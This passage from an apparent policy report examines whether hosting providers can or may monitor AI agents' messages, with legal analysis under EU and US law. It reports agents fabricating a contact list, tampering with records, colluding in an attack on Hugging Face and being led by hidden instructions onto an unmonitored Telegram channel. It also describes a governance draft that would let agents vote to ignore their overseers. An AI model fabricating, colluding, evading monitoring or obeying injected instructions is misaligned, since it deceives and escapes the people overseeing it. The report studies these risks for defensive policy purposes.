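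One of the report's examples shows how good records could help a host. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents built on different companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to find it, created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took this as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. If the file system had recorded who created each file and on what evidence, the empty file would have been much easier to recognise.

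Sage banned the o3 agent after months of false information. Reid and colleagues call the ban a genuine remedy, but say it came after the damage and worked only on Sage's own platform. Sage also set up all the agents itself, so it had more control over them than a marketplace has over its customers' agents.

The report offers much less to hosts on the open internet. No single platform connects all the agents there, so nobody can see all their activity or is responsible for monitoring it. A host that noticed a dangerous pattern could not stop it on other hosts' systems. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it halted a widely used service and turned out to be wrong. DseWiki, RubyGems and most of the other hosts in the 2026 cases are in this group. Agents used their systems without agreeing to any special rules, or at least without following them.

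Australia's government has not committed itself to any of these controls. The report presents them as options and makes no policy recommendations.

### Shared logs for the open internet

Wibowo and Polyzos want monitoring to cover the open internet too. They propose shared "ecosystem monitoring", which would identify agents, track them and attribute their actions across organisations. They take the idea from the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by AI safety scientists.

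Organisations would keep logs in compatible formats, and each request would carry a signature linking it to whoever started the task, even if several agents had passed the task along. After an accident, investigators could use the logs like an aircraft's flight recorder to reconstruct the decisions that led to it. The logs would leave out the companies' proprietary methods. Analysts could also combine records from several organisations to find a coordinated attack that looked harmless to each one.

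The RubyGems case suggests that combined records would be valuable. Researchers linked it to DseWiki only months later, by comparing the two sites' records. A shared system might have found the link in June, while the agents were still active on both sites.

Wibowo and Polyzos don't say who would run such a system, who could read the logs, how long hosts would keep them or who would pay. Flight recorders are useful because airlines have to carry them and official investigators have the authority to examine them, but neither condition holds for wikis. Wibowo and Polyzos also list privacy-preserving logs among the problems researchers still have to solve.

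What a host could contribute to a shared log would depend on whether messages were encrypted. Wibowo and Polyzos also describe SLIM, a messaging system that keeps a message encrypted until it reaches the receiving agents, so the companies relaying it see only metadata. If agents widely used systems like SLIM, only the operators could supply message content for the log.

### Quarantine lists enforced by cloud and internet companies

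The most demanding of these proposals is *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), an Internet-Draft, which is a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. The IETF does not endorse individual Internet-Drafts, and people are supposed to cite them only as work in progress. This version was due to expire on 30 July 2026. The draft is worth studying because it spells out what strict enforcement would involve, even though it does not look likely to become a standard.

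Each agent would run on top of a "kernel", a small trusted program that the agent cannot change. The kernel would intercept critical operations, such as running code, changing files or connecting to a network. It would record each one in a log where every entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so that deletions can be detected. It would then send the log to a regional authority, such as one for Europe or one for North America. The authority's software would search the logs for unusual behaviour and pass difficult cases to people.

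The authority would place each agent in one of five risk tiers. A simple chatbot, in the lowest tier, would check in once a day and need only a log. A trading bot would check in every five minutes and request approval for critical operations. An agent that runs critical infrastructure would be in continuous contact and would wait for the authority's answer before each critical operation. The authority should answer within a tenth of a second. In the top tier, for weapons and some very advanced systems, a person would take part in the decision.

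Hosting providers would mainly enforce the authorities' decisions. Every 15 minutes an authority would publish a signed list of quarantined agents. Cloud providers would check agents' certificates and refuse service to those on the list. Internet service providers would block the agents' traffic, partly through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to tell each other where to send data. Operators could face fines and lose their insurance cover, but they could appeal to an independent board. The cloud and internet companies would not need to read messages for this, because the agent's own kernel would supply the evidence.

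Blocking through BGP would be a crude way to stop a single agent. BGP works on ranges of network addresses, and several agents or customers can share one address, so blocking one could cut off the others. An agent able to rent a new machine might also have moved before the next list came out.

The draft also does little for a host that wants help. Its three triggers for quarantine are failed certification, repeated violations and tampering with the kernel. A complaint from a wiki is not a trigger, though an authority could presumably investigate the complaint and find a violation.

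A more worrying feature is that agents in the upper tiers can vote to ignore an order that seems badly wrong, such as a command to shut down a hospital. If more than three quarters vote to ignore it, the agents disregard the authority, restrict their own operations and alert a board of human reviewers. Aylward intends this as protection against a hacked authority, which is a real risk, but it also gives agents an approved way to organise against the people who oversee them. To guard against collusion, the draft requires every vote to carry a signature that is very hard to forge. Signatures keep out impostors but don't stop genuine agents from agreeing with each other, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents effectively did when they joined the attack on Hugging Face.

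The most useful part of the draft may be the log kept by a program that a developer's agents cannot reach. A developer could keep one on its own machines without waiting for an authority, a quarantine list or anyone else. After the tampering at OpenAI, such a log would have been more trustworthy than the records investigators had.

### What cloud providers can check

Cloud providers are an obvious place to put legal duties. A few large companies rent out much of the world's computing power, and they already know a good deal about their customers from billing them.

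*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and several co-authors, argues that governments should use cloud providers as intermediaries. Providers would protect the AI systems on their machines, keep records for policymakers, verify some facts about what customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules. Heim and his co-authors think providers could do much of this with information they largely have already. A provider could use technical data, such as the number and type of chips a customer rents and how long it uses them, to estimate how much computing power a job consumed. It could often also tell, without opening the customer's files, whether the customer was training a large model or running one.

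Monitoring computing use would work better for detecting training than for detecting agents' messages. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which is hard to hide from the company that owns them. Agent software that calls a model through an API needs about as much computing power as an ordinary web application. The agents' edits to DseWiki would have made no visible difference to Azure's usage figures.

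In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identities of their foreign customers. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have ordered providers to restrict or refuse accounts from particular people or countries.

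The department had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the executive order that called for the reports on AI training, but not the January 2021 order that called for the identity checks. On 16 November 2026, the department issued an interim rule on rented computing power. Interim rules can take effect while an agency is still considering comments, so the requirements may still change.

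Customer checks identify who rents a machine but don't show what the agents on it say. In the brake cable sale, Cloud A could verify the bicycle maker's address and bank account without learning about the offer of €3.20. The checks would also have added little in the German wiki case. The 2024 proposal was about foreign customers, so Microsoft would only have had to establish that OpenAI was American.

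The identity checks would be more useful against someone who rents machines under a false name to run harmful agents. They would make it harder for that person to open an account and easier for the police to find them later. But a criminal can pay somebody else to rent the machines, and the provider would then have verified the wrong person.

Cutting off a cloud customer is also a drastic step. If Cloud A closed the bicycle maker's account because one purchasing agent misbehaved, the closure might also take down the company's website and payroll. Cloud providers are likely to close accounts only in serious cases, which would rarely include spam on a small wiki. Suspending a single machine or blocking its access to one site would be more proportionate.

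### The proposals and the duties they would create

The table shows what each proposal would involve for hosting providers, and notes where somebody else would do the work.

| Proposal | Identify | Log | Retain | Inspect | Share | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Agents would carry identifiers | Mostly the deployer | No set period | Mostly the deployer | Left open | Left open |
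| Reid and colleagues, for shared environments | Link each agent to an organisation | A shared log with signed entries | No set period | Patterns across all agents, as they happen | Results and incident reports among participants | Suspend agents or pause activity |
| Wibowo and Polyzos | Signed requests | Logs in compatible formats | No set period | Combined records, by an unnamed body | Across organisations | No specific duty |
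| Aylward | Check agents' certificates | The agent's kernel, not the host | No set period | The regional authority | Hosts receive the quarantine list | Cloud and internet companies |
| *Governing Through the Cloud* | Check customers | Customers' use of computing power | Left to regulators | Size and type of job, not messages | With government | Act against customers |
| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Foreign customers | Identity and account details | Two years after closure or last use | No messages | Reports on some AI training | Accounts the department names |

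Only the Commerce Department's proposal set a retention period, although a log's usefulness can depend on how long it is kept. If DseWiki and RubyGems had deleted their records after 30 days, the investigators would have had very little to compare.

### What recording and inspection would cost

None of these proposals includes a reliable estimate of what hosts would pay. Aylward argues that certification would pay for itself through cheaper insurance and better access to customers, but those benefits would go to operators. The draft gives no figures for the cloud and internet companies that would enforce the list.

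The 2026 cases give a rough idea of how long inspection would take. OpenAI's agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. At one minute each, a person would need almost 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to inspect them. The nearly 17,000 edits on DseWiki would take about seven working weeks. Storing this much text costs almost nothing, so a duty to log would be fairly cheap for a site of that size, but most hosts could not meet a duty to have people inspect everything.

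Software would therefore have to do most of the reading, and how well it can do so is a separate question. Reid and colleagues suggest using automatic rules for low-risk actions and leaving the serious ones to people. This suits an operator, which knows what its agents are meant to do, but a host does not know the task, so it often can't tell a serious message from a trivial one.

Counting messages would cost hosts much less than reading them. DseWiki had been almost inactive for a decade, so even a very simple traffic alarm would have gone off within hours of the flood in June. Such an alarm would miss a board with little traffic, but it needs only metadata and would have caught most of the activity that burdened hosts in 2026. A law that required hosts to count messages first and inspect only what looked abnormal would reduce coverage somewhat but save hosts a great deal of money.

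The cost would also fall unevenly. A marketplace can recover it through the fees it charges sellers, and a large cloud provider can spread it over millions of customers. A package registry run by a non-profit has neither option, and would probably have to take the money from other security work.

### Hosts too small to comply

DseWiki already recorded more than many of these proposals would require, but it lacked the people to inspect what it recorded. A legal duty to inspect would not have given its operator more time, and an owner facing a fine might have shut down the site or closed it to new contributors.

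Legislators usually deal with this by exempting small organisations. Here an exemption would leave out many of the sites that matter, since most of the outside sites that agents used in 2026 were obscure. If only large hosts inspected traffic, agents looking for somewhere to write would find that the small sites still worked. They would not need to know about the law, because they would keep using whatever sites had not blocked them.

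Helping small hosts would be more realistic than imposing duties on them. Email providers have long shared lists of addresses that send spam, and a similar service could circulate the addresses and repeated strings of text that agents leave behind. RubyGems could have contributed entries in May, and DseWiki could have checked new edits against them automatically. Volunteers found many of the other boards in September by searching for repeated text. Somebody would need to maintain the service and remove mistaken entries, because a wrong entry could lock an innocent person out of hundreds of sites at once. Developers or large cloud providers could reasonably pay for it.

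### Traffic that moves abroad or needs no host

An operator that wants to avoid inspection can rent machines in a country that does not require it. Aylward treats this as one of the main threats to the scheme and relies on regional authorities and network blocking to deal with it. But an authority can most easily quarantine agents that have registered with it. An agent that has never registered has no certificate to withdraw, and over HTTPS its visit to a website can look like anyone else's. Internet providers could instead block all traffic from uncooperative countries, but that would cut off everyone there.

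Operators can also avoid hosting providers by running open models on their own computers and having their agents exchange encrypted messages directly. Only network operators would carry the traffic, and they could not read it. Anyone planning a serious crime with agents would probably choose a setup like this, so inspection by hosting providers would mostly catch careless offenders.

Agents can also leave a monitored channel during a task. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security research group, with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Hidden instructions made the agent set up a new chat connection, and it then accepted messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. A marketplace with perfect records of its own channels would have missed those messages. Reid and colleagues suggest that operators let their agents connect only to approved services, but a host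 cannot impose that restriction for them.

Some agents can change hosts more easily than others. The three cable suppliers in the example can't take their agents to a marketplace with no buyers, so a marketplace that sets strict rules will keep most of its sellers. OpenAI's agents weren't tied to DseWiki in this way, because they needed only a page that would store text.

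## The case against general monitoring by hosting providers

Operators who want to avoid inspection can often do so, and a duty to inspect everything would therefore fall mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. Opponents of general monitoring argue that it would expose those people's private affairs and create records that thieves would want. They also expect governments or companies to later use the same system to monitor human speech. Most of these arguments come from a long European dispute over scanning private chats, and they apply to some uses of agents better than others.

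### What agents' messages reveal about people

Agents can do little for people without passing on facts about them, so a host that read agents' messages would learn about customers, job candidates and employees. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common business agents by what they do and which laws apply. A customer service agent looks up orders and pays refunds. A recruitment agent reads CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails. A finance agent extracts data from invoices and triggers payments. All three handle personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies.

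A hosting provider that monitored agents' traffic would also learn business secrets. In the brake cable sale, the supplier's agent looks up the lowest price it can accept. If Cloud B inspected that traffic and also ran a marketplace for bicycle parts, it could use the price against its own customer.

US prosecutors once accused an executive at an email host of similar monitoring. Interloc, a listing service for rare books, gave book dealers email accounts, and the executive allegedly had software copy their incoming messages from Amazon before delivering them. According to *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, a US Justice Department manual, appeals judges first upheld the dismissal of the case because the messages were in a computer's storage when the software copied them. The full appeals court reversed that decision in 2005.

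Monitoring an agent can also mean monitoring the employees who use it. An agent's log may show when a clerk gave it an instruction and how long she took to approve the result. France's data protection regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million for monitoring workers too closely. In December 2025 a court cut the fine to €15 million but upheld most of the decision. That case didn't involve agents, but a detailed agent log could be open to the same objection.

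The unsanctioned message boards of 2026 carried little information of this kind. The privacy argument is about agents that work for customers, and it will matter more as companies connect more such agents.

### The hospital and the software company

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) is an American research centre that generally prefers light regulation. In comments to NIST, it argues that companies can't secure their agents without detailed records of what the agents do, but that privacy law makes those records risky to keep. It calls this the "telemetry paradox".

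Suppose a hospital uses an agent to help process insurance claims, and someone hides an instruction in an invoice that tells the agent to pay a different bank account. To catch this, the hospital's security staff need a log of the agent's actions and written reasoning, which would show that it read the invoice and then changed the account. The log would also contain patients' names, diagnoses and treatments. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally limits the use of health information to the minimum a task requires, and the GDPR may add stricter rules if some of the patients are European. But if the hospital removes the medical details from the log, its staff may no longer be able to tell a false claim from a real one.

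Having a hosting provider inspect the messages would make this worse, because another company would hold the diagnoses and would know less than the hospital about which claims looked wrong. HIPAA lets a hospital share records with a contractor that agrees to protect them, but only for work on the hospital's behalf, not for a general search for misuse by agents.

The second example is a company that sells online software to many businesses and runs an agent with access to all of their accounts. If an attacker takes over the agent, it may move from one customer's account to another. To detect this, the company needs to know what the agent normally does across many sessions. Suppose one customer's contract requires the company to delete logs after 30 days, another allows a year, and a third bars most staff from seeing them. If the company applies the strictest terms to everyone, it has only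 a month of history for comparison. If it keeps each customer's logs separate, it can't easily see the agent move between accounts.

ICLE says privacy law rarely forbids such monitoring outright, but companies do too little of it because they can't predict what a regulator or court will accept. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and it has ordered Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, to delete data it no longer needed. A company could therefore face regulatory action for monitoring its systems too little or for keeping too much data.

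To show why uncertainty matters, ICLE uses a model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a breach that would cost it €1 million, so its expected loss is €100,000. In the cases Gordon and Loeb studied, the company should spend at most 1/e of that expected loss on prevention, or about €37,000, because each extra euro buys less protection than the one before. Legal advice and deletion software make monitoring more expensive without making it better at catching attackers, so the company has reason to do less of it.

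The model gives a reason why a company might log too little, but it doesn't show how many do. ICLE's evidence comes from other fields. For example, it cites research finding that when uncertainty is high, firms' investment responds about half as strongly to new demand in the first year. ICLE doesn't oppose monitoring, and it wants NIST to define which security records are necessary so that companies can keep them with less legal risk. Its examples support limited monitoring by the company that runs the agent much more strongly than they support a host reading everyone's messages.

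### Stolen logs and new uses

Logs of agents' messages that help security teams could also be useful to thieves. In 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into several US phone companies and reportedly reached systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. A store of agents' messages from thousands of businesses would be at least as attractive to hackers. Agents have also shown, in OpenAI's package store, that they can take over the system holding their own messages.

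The monitoring software can leak information too. ICLE cites research showing that attackers who exploited filters on an AI system's inputs and outputs could extract private information at much higher rates than by attacking the model alone. For example, they might send many guesses and note which ones the filter blocked.

A system built to monitor agents would also be hard to confine to them. Hosts often can't tell agents from people, so to inspect every agent's messages they would have to inspect people's messages as well. Once the system was running, hosts could use it to look for something else just by changing its settings.

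The EU's experience with chat scanning gives opponents some support. Since 2021, a temporary exception to privacy law has let messaging services scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, and the EU extended it in 2024. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted against another extension by 311 to 228, and its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) announced that the exception would end after 3 April. Member states approved a revived version on 23 July. According to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), it lasts until 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi mocks the idea that the measure is still "temporary".

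Negotiators are also discussing a permanent law, which some governments want to cover more. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that, in a leaked document, Germany, France and Spain favour voluntary scans for previously unknown images and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Known images are easier to find because software can compare each file with a list. To detect grooming, software has to interpret what people mean, and it would have to do the same to detect price-fixing between agents. In an open letter in December, more than 600 scientists and security experts wrote that nobody can currently build a reliable system of this kind with an error rate below a few percent.

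Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images, told TechRadar that scanning only individual suspects' messages would be a mistake, given the scale of the problem. When the exception was about to lapse, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

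The dispute also shows that legislators can resist expansion. After five years the exception still covers only child abuse material. Both Parliament and the member states now reject scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org. A monitoring law for agents could include similar limits, but opponents could reasonably expect pressure to loosen them after every serious incident.

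### What EU law allows a host to do

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets the basic rules for hosts in the EU, including cloud providers, web hosts and social networks. A hobby wiki may fall outside it, because the Act applies to services that normally earn money in some way.

Under Article 6, which appears in Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, a host isn't liable for illegal material a user stores if the host doesn't know it is illegal, or removes it quickly once it knows. In a claim for damages, being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent also counts as knowing. The exemption doesn't cover users who act under the host's authority or control, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on it for messages its own agents left in its package store.

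Hosts often learn about illegal material from a notice. Suppose the brake cable supplier finds its password on a public page where agents leave notes. It can send the host the page's address, an explanation, its contact details and a statement that it believes the claim is accurate. Under Article 16, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the notice gives the host knowledge if a diligent host could see that the material is illegal without "a detailed legal examination". A notice about a stolen password would probably meet that test, but one about messages in which three agents settle on €4.50 a cable probably wouldn't, because the host would have to study the market first.

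Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*, rules out any "general obligation to monitor" what users send or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Authorities can still order a host to deal with a particular infringement. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the ban to Netlog, a social network, and ruled that a national court could not make it filter all its users' files for copyrighted music. A national law that made Cloud B read every agent's messages would very likely fail for the same reason. The EU could amend Article 8, but the Court of Justice also relied on fundamental rights, which are much harder to change.

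The ban still allows a host to monitor voluntarily, and under Article 7 a host doesn't lose its exemption just for checking in good faith. But once a host finds something illegal, it has knowledge of it and must act, so a host that monitors more takes on more work and more legal risk.

Voluntary monitoring must also comply with the GDPR. A company must collect personal data for a stated purpose, use no more than it needs and delete it when it is no longer needed. The GDPR sets no standard period for keeping security logs. It also requires companies to protect the data they hold, which they can hardly do without some logging. The EU AI Act's logging duties do not resolve this tension, because its rule on keeping logs is subject to data protection law.

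To justify monitoring under the GDPR, a host would most likely rely on "legitimate interests". It would have to name a genuine interest and show that the monitoring is necessary for it and that people's rights don't outweigh it. EU data protection authorities recognise network security as a standard example of such an interest, so counting requests in order to stop a flood of traffic should pass fairly easily. Reading every message in case two agents are fixing prices would be much harder to justify. For health data, a legitimate interest isn't enough, and the host needs one of a short list of stricter grounds.

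A cloud provider usually handles customers' data only on the customers' instructions. If Cloud A searched the bicycle maker's messages for its own reasons, it would become responsible for that search under the GDPR and would need its own legal basis for it.

The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law from 2002, protects communications even when they contain no personal data. It requires member states to forbid anyone except the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting messages on public communications services without the users' consent. It also protects metadata, which providers must generally erase or make anonymous once they have delivered the message and no longer need the metadata for billing. Because of these rules, messaging services needed a special exception to scan for child abuse material, and that exception wouldn't let them search for price-fixing or stolen passwords.

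The directive may also restrict monitoring software on a customer's own device. A company generally needs consent to store or read information there, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. ICLE notes that it is unresolved whether that exemption covers tools that record an agent's actions on the device.

### What US law allows a host to do

American hosts have more freedom to look at messages than to share them. They also have less reason to worry about liability, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from most civil claims over users' posts, even posts they knew about.

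The Wiretap Act makes intercepting the content of a communication a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) lists the main exceptions. A provider's staff may intercept messages when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. Anyone may intercept a message with the consent of one of the parties, unless they do so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Anyone may also read messages on a system open to the general public, which would include most wikis.

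The provider exception bars providers of "wire communication" from random monitoring except for quality control. The Act defines wire communication as including a human voice, so the ban protects phone calls but not text between agents. A host would still have to show that reading the text was necessary to run or protect its own service. Cloud B could probably justify looking for an attack on its machines, but it would struggle to justify looking for a cartel in brake cables, because the cartel doesn't harm those machines.

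The Stored Communications Act covers stored messages. A provider may authorise access to its own system, so it can generally read what it stores without breaking this Act, but the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) limits what it may then pass on. The table shows how the two Acts together apply to a provider that serves the public, leaving aside state law and customers' contracts.

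| What the host does | Message content | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects its own systems | Allowed where necessary to run or protect the service, or with one party's consent | Allowed to guard against fraud and abuse |
| Shares with another host | Forbidden without an exception, such as the sender's or recipient's consent | Generally allowed |
| Volunteers it to the government | Forbidden without an exception, such as an emergency | Forbidden without an exception, such as an emergency |
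| Answers a government demand | Usually needs a warrant | Needs a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the record |

Under these rules, Cloud A and Cloud B could generally match their records of which machines contacted each other and when, but they could pool the text of the negotiation only if one of the two firms agreed. This makes cross-platform monitoring much easier with metadata than with message text.

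Providers may also give the police messages that they obtained "inadvertently" and that seem to concern a crime. A host that searched every message for crimes could hardly claim to have obtained the results inadvertently. It might rely on another exception, such as the one for protecting its own property, but only for crimes that threatened that property.

A legal duty to search would also create a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies acting on their own. If Congress made hosts search everyone's messages, courts might treat the hosts as acting for the government, and defendants could try to have the evidence thrown out. US law avoids this problem with child abuse material. It requires providers to report what they find but expressly doesn't require them to look for it.

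A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that monitor their systems "for cybersecurity purposes" and share signs of an attack. Congress let it lapse in September 2025, revived it until January 2026 and then extended it to 30 September 2026. ICLE, writing before that last date, considers such short renewals a poor basis for long-term investment. The law is also ill-suited to records that a company uses for billing or product improvement as well as security.

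### Messages that no human wrote

Privacy law developed around people's letters and phone calls, but the GDPR covers personal data whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. If an agent writes that a patient has diabetes, the message contains that patient's personal data.

The wording of the Wiretap Act also suggests that messages between agents are protected. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe an oral communication as one "uttered by a person", but an electronic communication as any transfer of writing, data or signals "of any nature", with no mention of who produced it. The Act excludes signals from tracking devices, an exclusion that would make little sense if messages from machines were never covered. In its report, the U.S. Senate (1986) argued that, for stored messages, a person's or business's interest in its records should stay the same when another company's computer holds them.

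In the US, it is harder to say how the rest of the Act would apply. An agent isn't a legal person, so the party that can consent to interception is presumably its operator. But a court might treat the person the agent is helping as that party, or find that an agent that broke its operator's rules had no authority to communicate for anyone. ICLE points out that the text an agent sends to a tool could count as message content under one provision and as technical data under another. It adds that the person with the most to lose may be a third party whose message the agent was processing.

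European law on confidential communications is less clear. The ePrivacy Directive defines a communication as information exchanged between a finite number of "parties", which could include two companies' agents. But the EU's telecoms code describes messaging services as services people use to contact each other. Its introductory text says that messages involving companies count if people act on the companies' behalf or take part on at least one side. In the brake cable sale, people instructed both agents, but nobody wrote or read the messages as they passed. A court could decide that those people were acting through their agents, or that nobody took part. The code separately covers services that carry data between machines, so a network operator probably has to keep the traffic confidential in either case.

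If courts decided that agents' messages had no legal protection as communications, a host could read them more freely, but people would have a strong reason not to let agents handle anything private. A company could also remove the protection from human messages by having an agent rewrite them. These seem good reasons to protect a message according to whose affairs it concerns, regardless of who or what wrote it.

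### Less intrusive designs

Many opponents of general monitoring would accept narrower forms. ICLE is most willing to relax legal limits on records that companies use mainly to detect or trace breaches, that reveal less than message content, and that companies delete after a set period and don't reuse for other purposes. It would keep the limits on general interception because they help prevent mass surveillance.

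A host that monitored only metadata would not read the messages, so it could not tell price-fixing from an ordinary sale. This approach also protects privacy less than it seems to. If a hospital's agent contacts a cancer clinic's agent just after a patient's appointment, the timing alone may reveal the diagnosis.

Under short retention, a host would delete content after a few days. This limits what a thief can steal but also destroys evidence, such as the text that linked RubyGems to DseWiki. The host could instead keep a fingerprint of each text, a short code computed from it, for about six months. Two hosts could then find identical messages by comparing codes, without storing the words. However, a small change to the text produces a different code, and someone could still discover a short message by computing the codes of likely guesses.

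Automated summaries would show staff only general descriptions of the messages, such as "agents asking for delivery dates". Anthropic described a system of this kind, called Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation without private details, and the software groups similar summaries and hides groups below a minimum size. But a threshold that protects individuals can also hide an unusual threat. A host that showed only groups involving many different customers would have hidden a board used by 1,200 agents of a single company. The software would also process every message, so European privacy law would apply even if no employee read one.

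Hosting providers could scan messages on processors that keep a program's memory encrypted, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The processor also signs a statement of exactly which program it is running. An agent's software could check that statement before sending its messages, and the program would release only an alert if it found, say, a stolen password. Staff could no longer go back over old messages when they learned of a new threat. Everyone would also have to trust the chip maker and whoever wrote the search rules, since the program could look for political opinions as easily as for passwords. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract data from such hardware.

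One alternative to general monitoring is access by court order, where a host would read messages only if a judge found grounds to suspect a particular customer. A similar European Commission proposal on child abuse material would let a court or independent authority order a service to scan for up to 24 months, or 12 months for grooming, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. Parliament would limit these orders to suspects identified by a judicial authority. For agents, the main drawback would be delay, because an attack like the one on Hugging Face can take only about a day to organise. A judge would also need evidence, and nobody suspected the agents on the German wiki until their pages appeared.

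US law addresses part of the delay: while the government applies for access, it can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90. A host could combine several of these designs, for example by watching metadata for sudden floods, saving the relevant text when one occurs, and letting staff read it only with the customer's agreement or an order. This would have suited most of the floods of 2026, but not a board with little traffic.

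### Spam filters and consent by contract

Supporters of monitoring reply that hosts already do a lot of it. Email services check incoming messages for spam and malware, and few people call that mass surveillance. Supporters argue that if software may scan messages between people for viruses, it should also be allowed to scan messages between agents for attacks.

In a joint opinion in 2006, European data protection authorities accepted virus and spam filters for email, largely because providers have to keep their services secure and working. They didn't accept scanning for other specific kinds of content unless the users had consented. By that reasoning, a host could scan for hidden instructions that try to take over the receiving agent, since such an attack works much like a virus and the recipient wants protection from it. Such scanning would cover much of the harmful text on a site like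 Moltbook.

Collusion differs from spam because neither party wants the host to find it. The comparison with spam filters therefore fails for collusion, which is where supporters have their best argument that only a host can see the harm. Supporters could still argue that searching messages for collusion benefits the public, but they would need a new law to permit it, at least in Europe.

They also point out that business customers can agree to monitoring in their contracts. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one party's consent is usually enough, so the bicycle maker could let Cloud A read both sides of its negotiation. The contract would have to describe the monitoring clearly. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit over Google's scanning of Gmail for advertising, partly because the company's terms didn't clearly tell users about the scanning.

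One business's consent to monitoring may not be enough under state law. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. In February 2025, a federal court there let a case proceed against Google over an AI service that businesses had chosen to handle customers' calls. The callers claimed that Google had listened in without their permission. A cloud provider that read messages between agents might face similar claims from the other party to the exchange, if courts decided that the law covered such messages.

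A business can't consent to monitoring on behalf of a patient or job applicant by signing a contract with its hosting provider. Under the GDPR, a hospital with a legal basis for monitoring could instruct its cloud provider to monitor the hospital's own agent, but it couldn't sign away the privacy of everyone whose details the agent handled. If every major cloud provider demanded a monitoring clause, a small business would also have little choice about signing.

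Contracts therefore work best when customers ask a host to protect their own agents. A cloud provider could sell this as an optional service, with its purpose and retention period written into the agreement. That would help many businesses, but an operator planning to misuse agents wouldn't buy it.

The supporters' reply is much stronger for public pages. Anyone could read what the agents wrote on DseWiki, and the Wiretap Act allows a host to read public posts. The GDPR still limits what a host may do with personal data in those posts, but checking new ones for spam or attacks is easy to justify. The privacy case therefore gives DseWiki's operator little reason not to read agents' posts, but it is a much stronger objection to a rule that would make Cloud B open the private messages of every business that rents its machines.

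## Whether monitoring can find harmful messages in time

A host that may lawfully read agents' messages still has to process a large volume of them, pick out the harmful ones without too many false alarms, and work out whose agents wrote them, all before most of the damage happens. The evidence from 2026 suggests that whole message boards are easier to find than single messages, and that developers are better placed than hosts to do this monitoring.

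### What it took to read one board

Wijk and colleagues seem to have made the greatest effort to read agents' messages, examining the main board in OpenAI's package store. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI models to study five days of messages.

The investigators began with about 20 million files and folders from the part of the store that held the board. About 1.2 million had names starting with the same two letters, which agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were pieces of files that agents had cut up to send. After putting the pieces together, they had about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. Sorting was this easy only because the agents wanted to find each other's messages and labelled them consistently.

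The messages made little sense without knowing what the agents sending them were doing, so the investigators also needed about 1,300 transcripts. Many of these ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The three investigators could not have read them all in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it.

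Some of the analysis was wrong. The model overlooked a lot of data when preparing one chart and made up differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

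Their early drafts also relied on a poor sample. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for any agent that had touched the board, and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts. The investigators then had a little over 90% of the activity on the board and rewrote much of their report. They still lacked messages that agents had exchanged elsewhere, and almost everything from before 7 July. A host that searches only for signs of a known attack could easily miss most of what happened.

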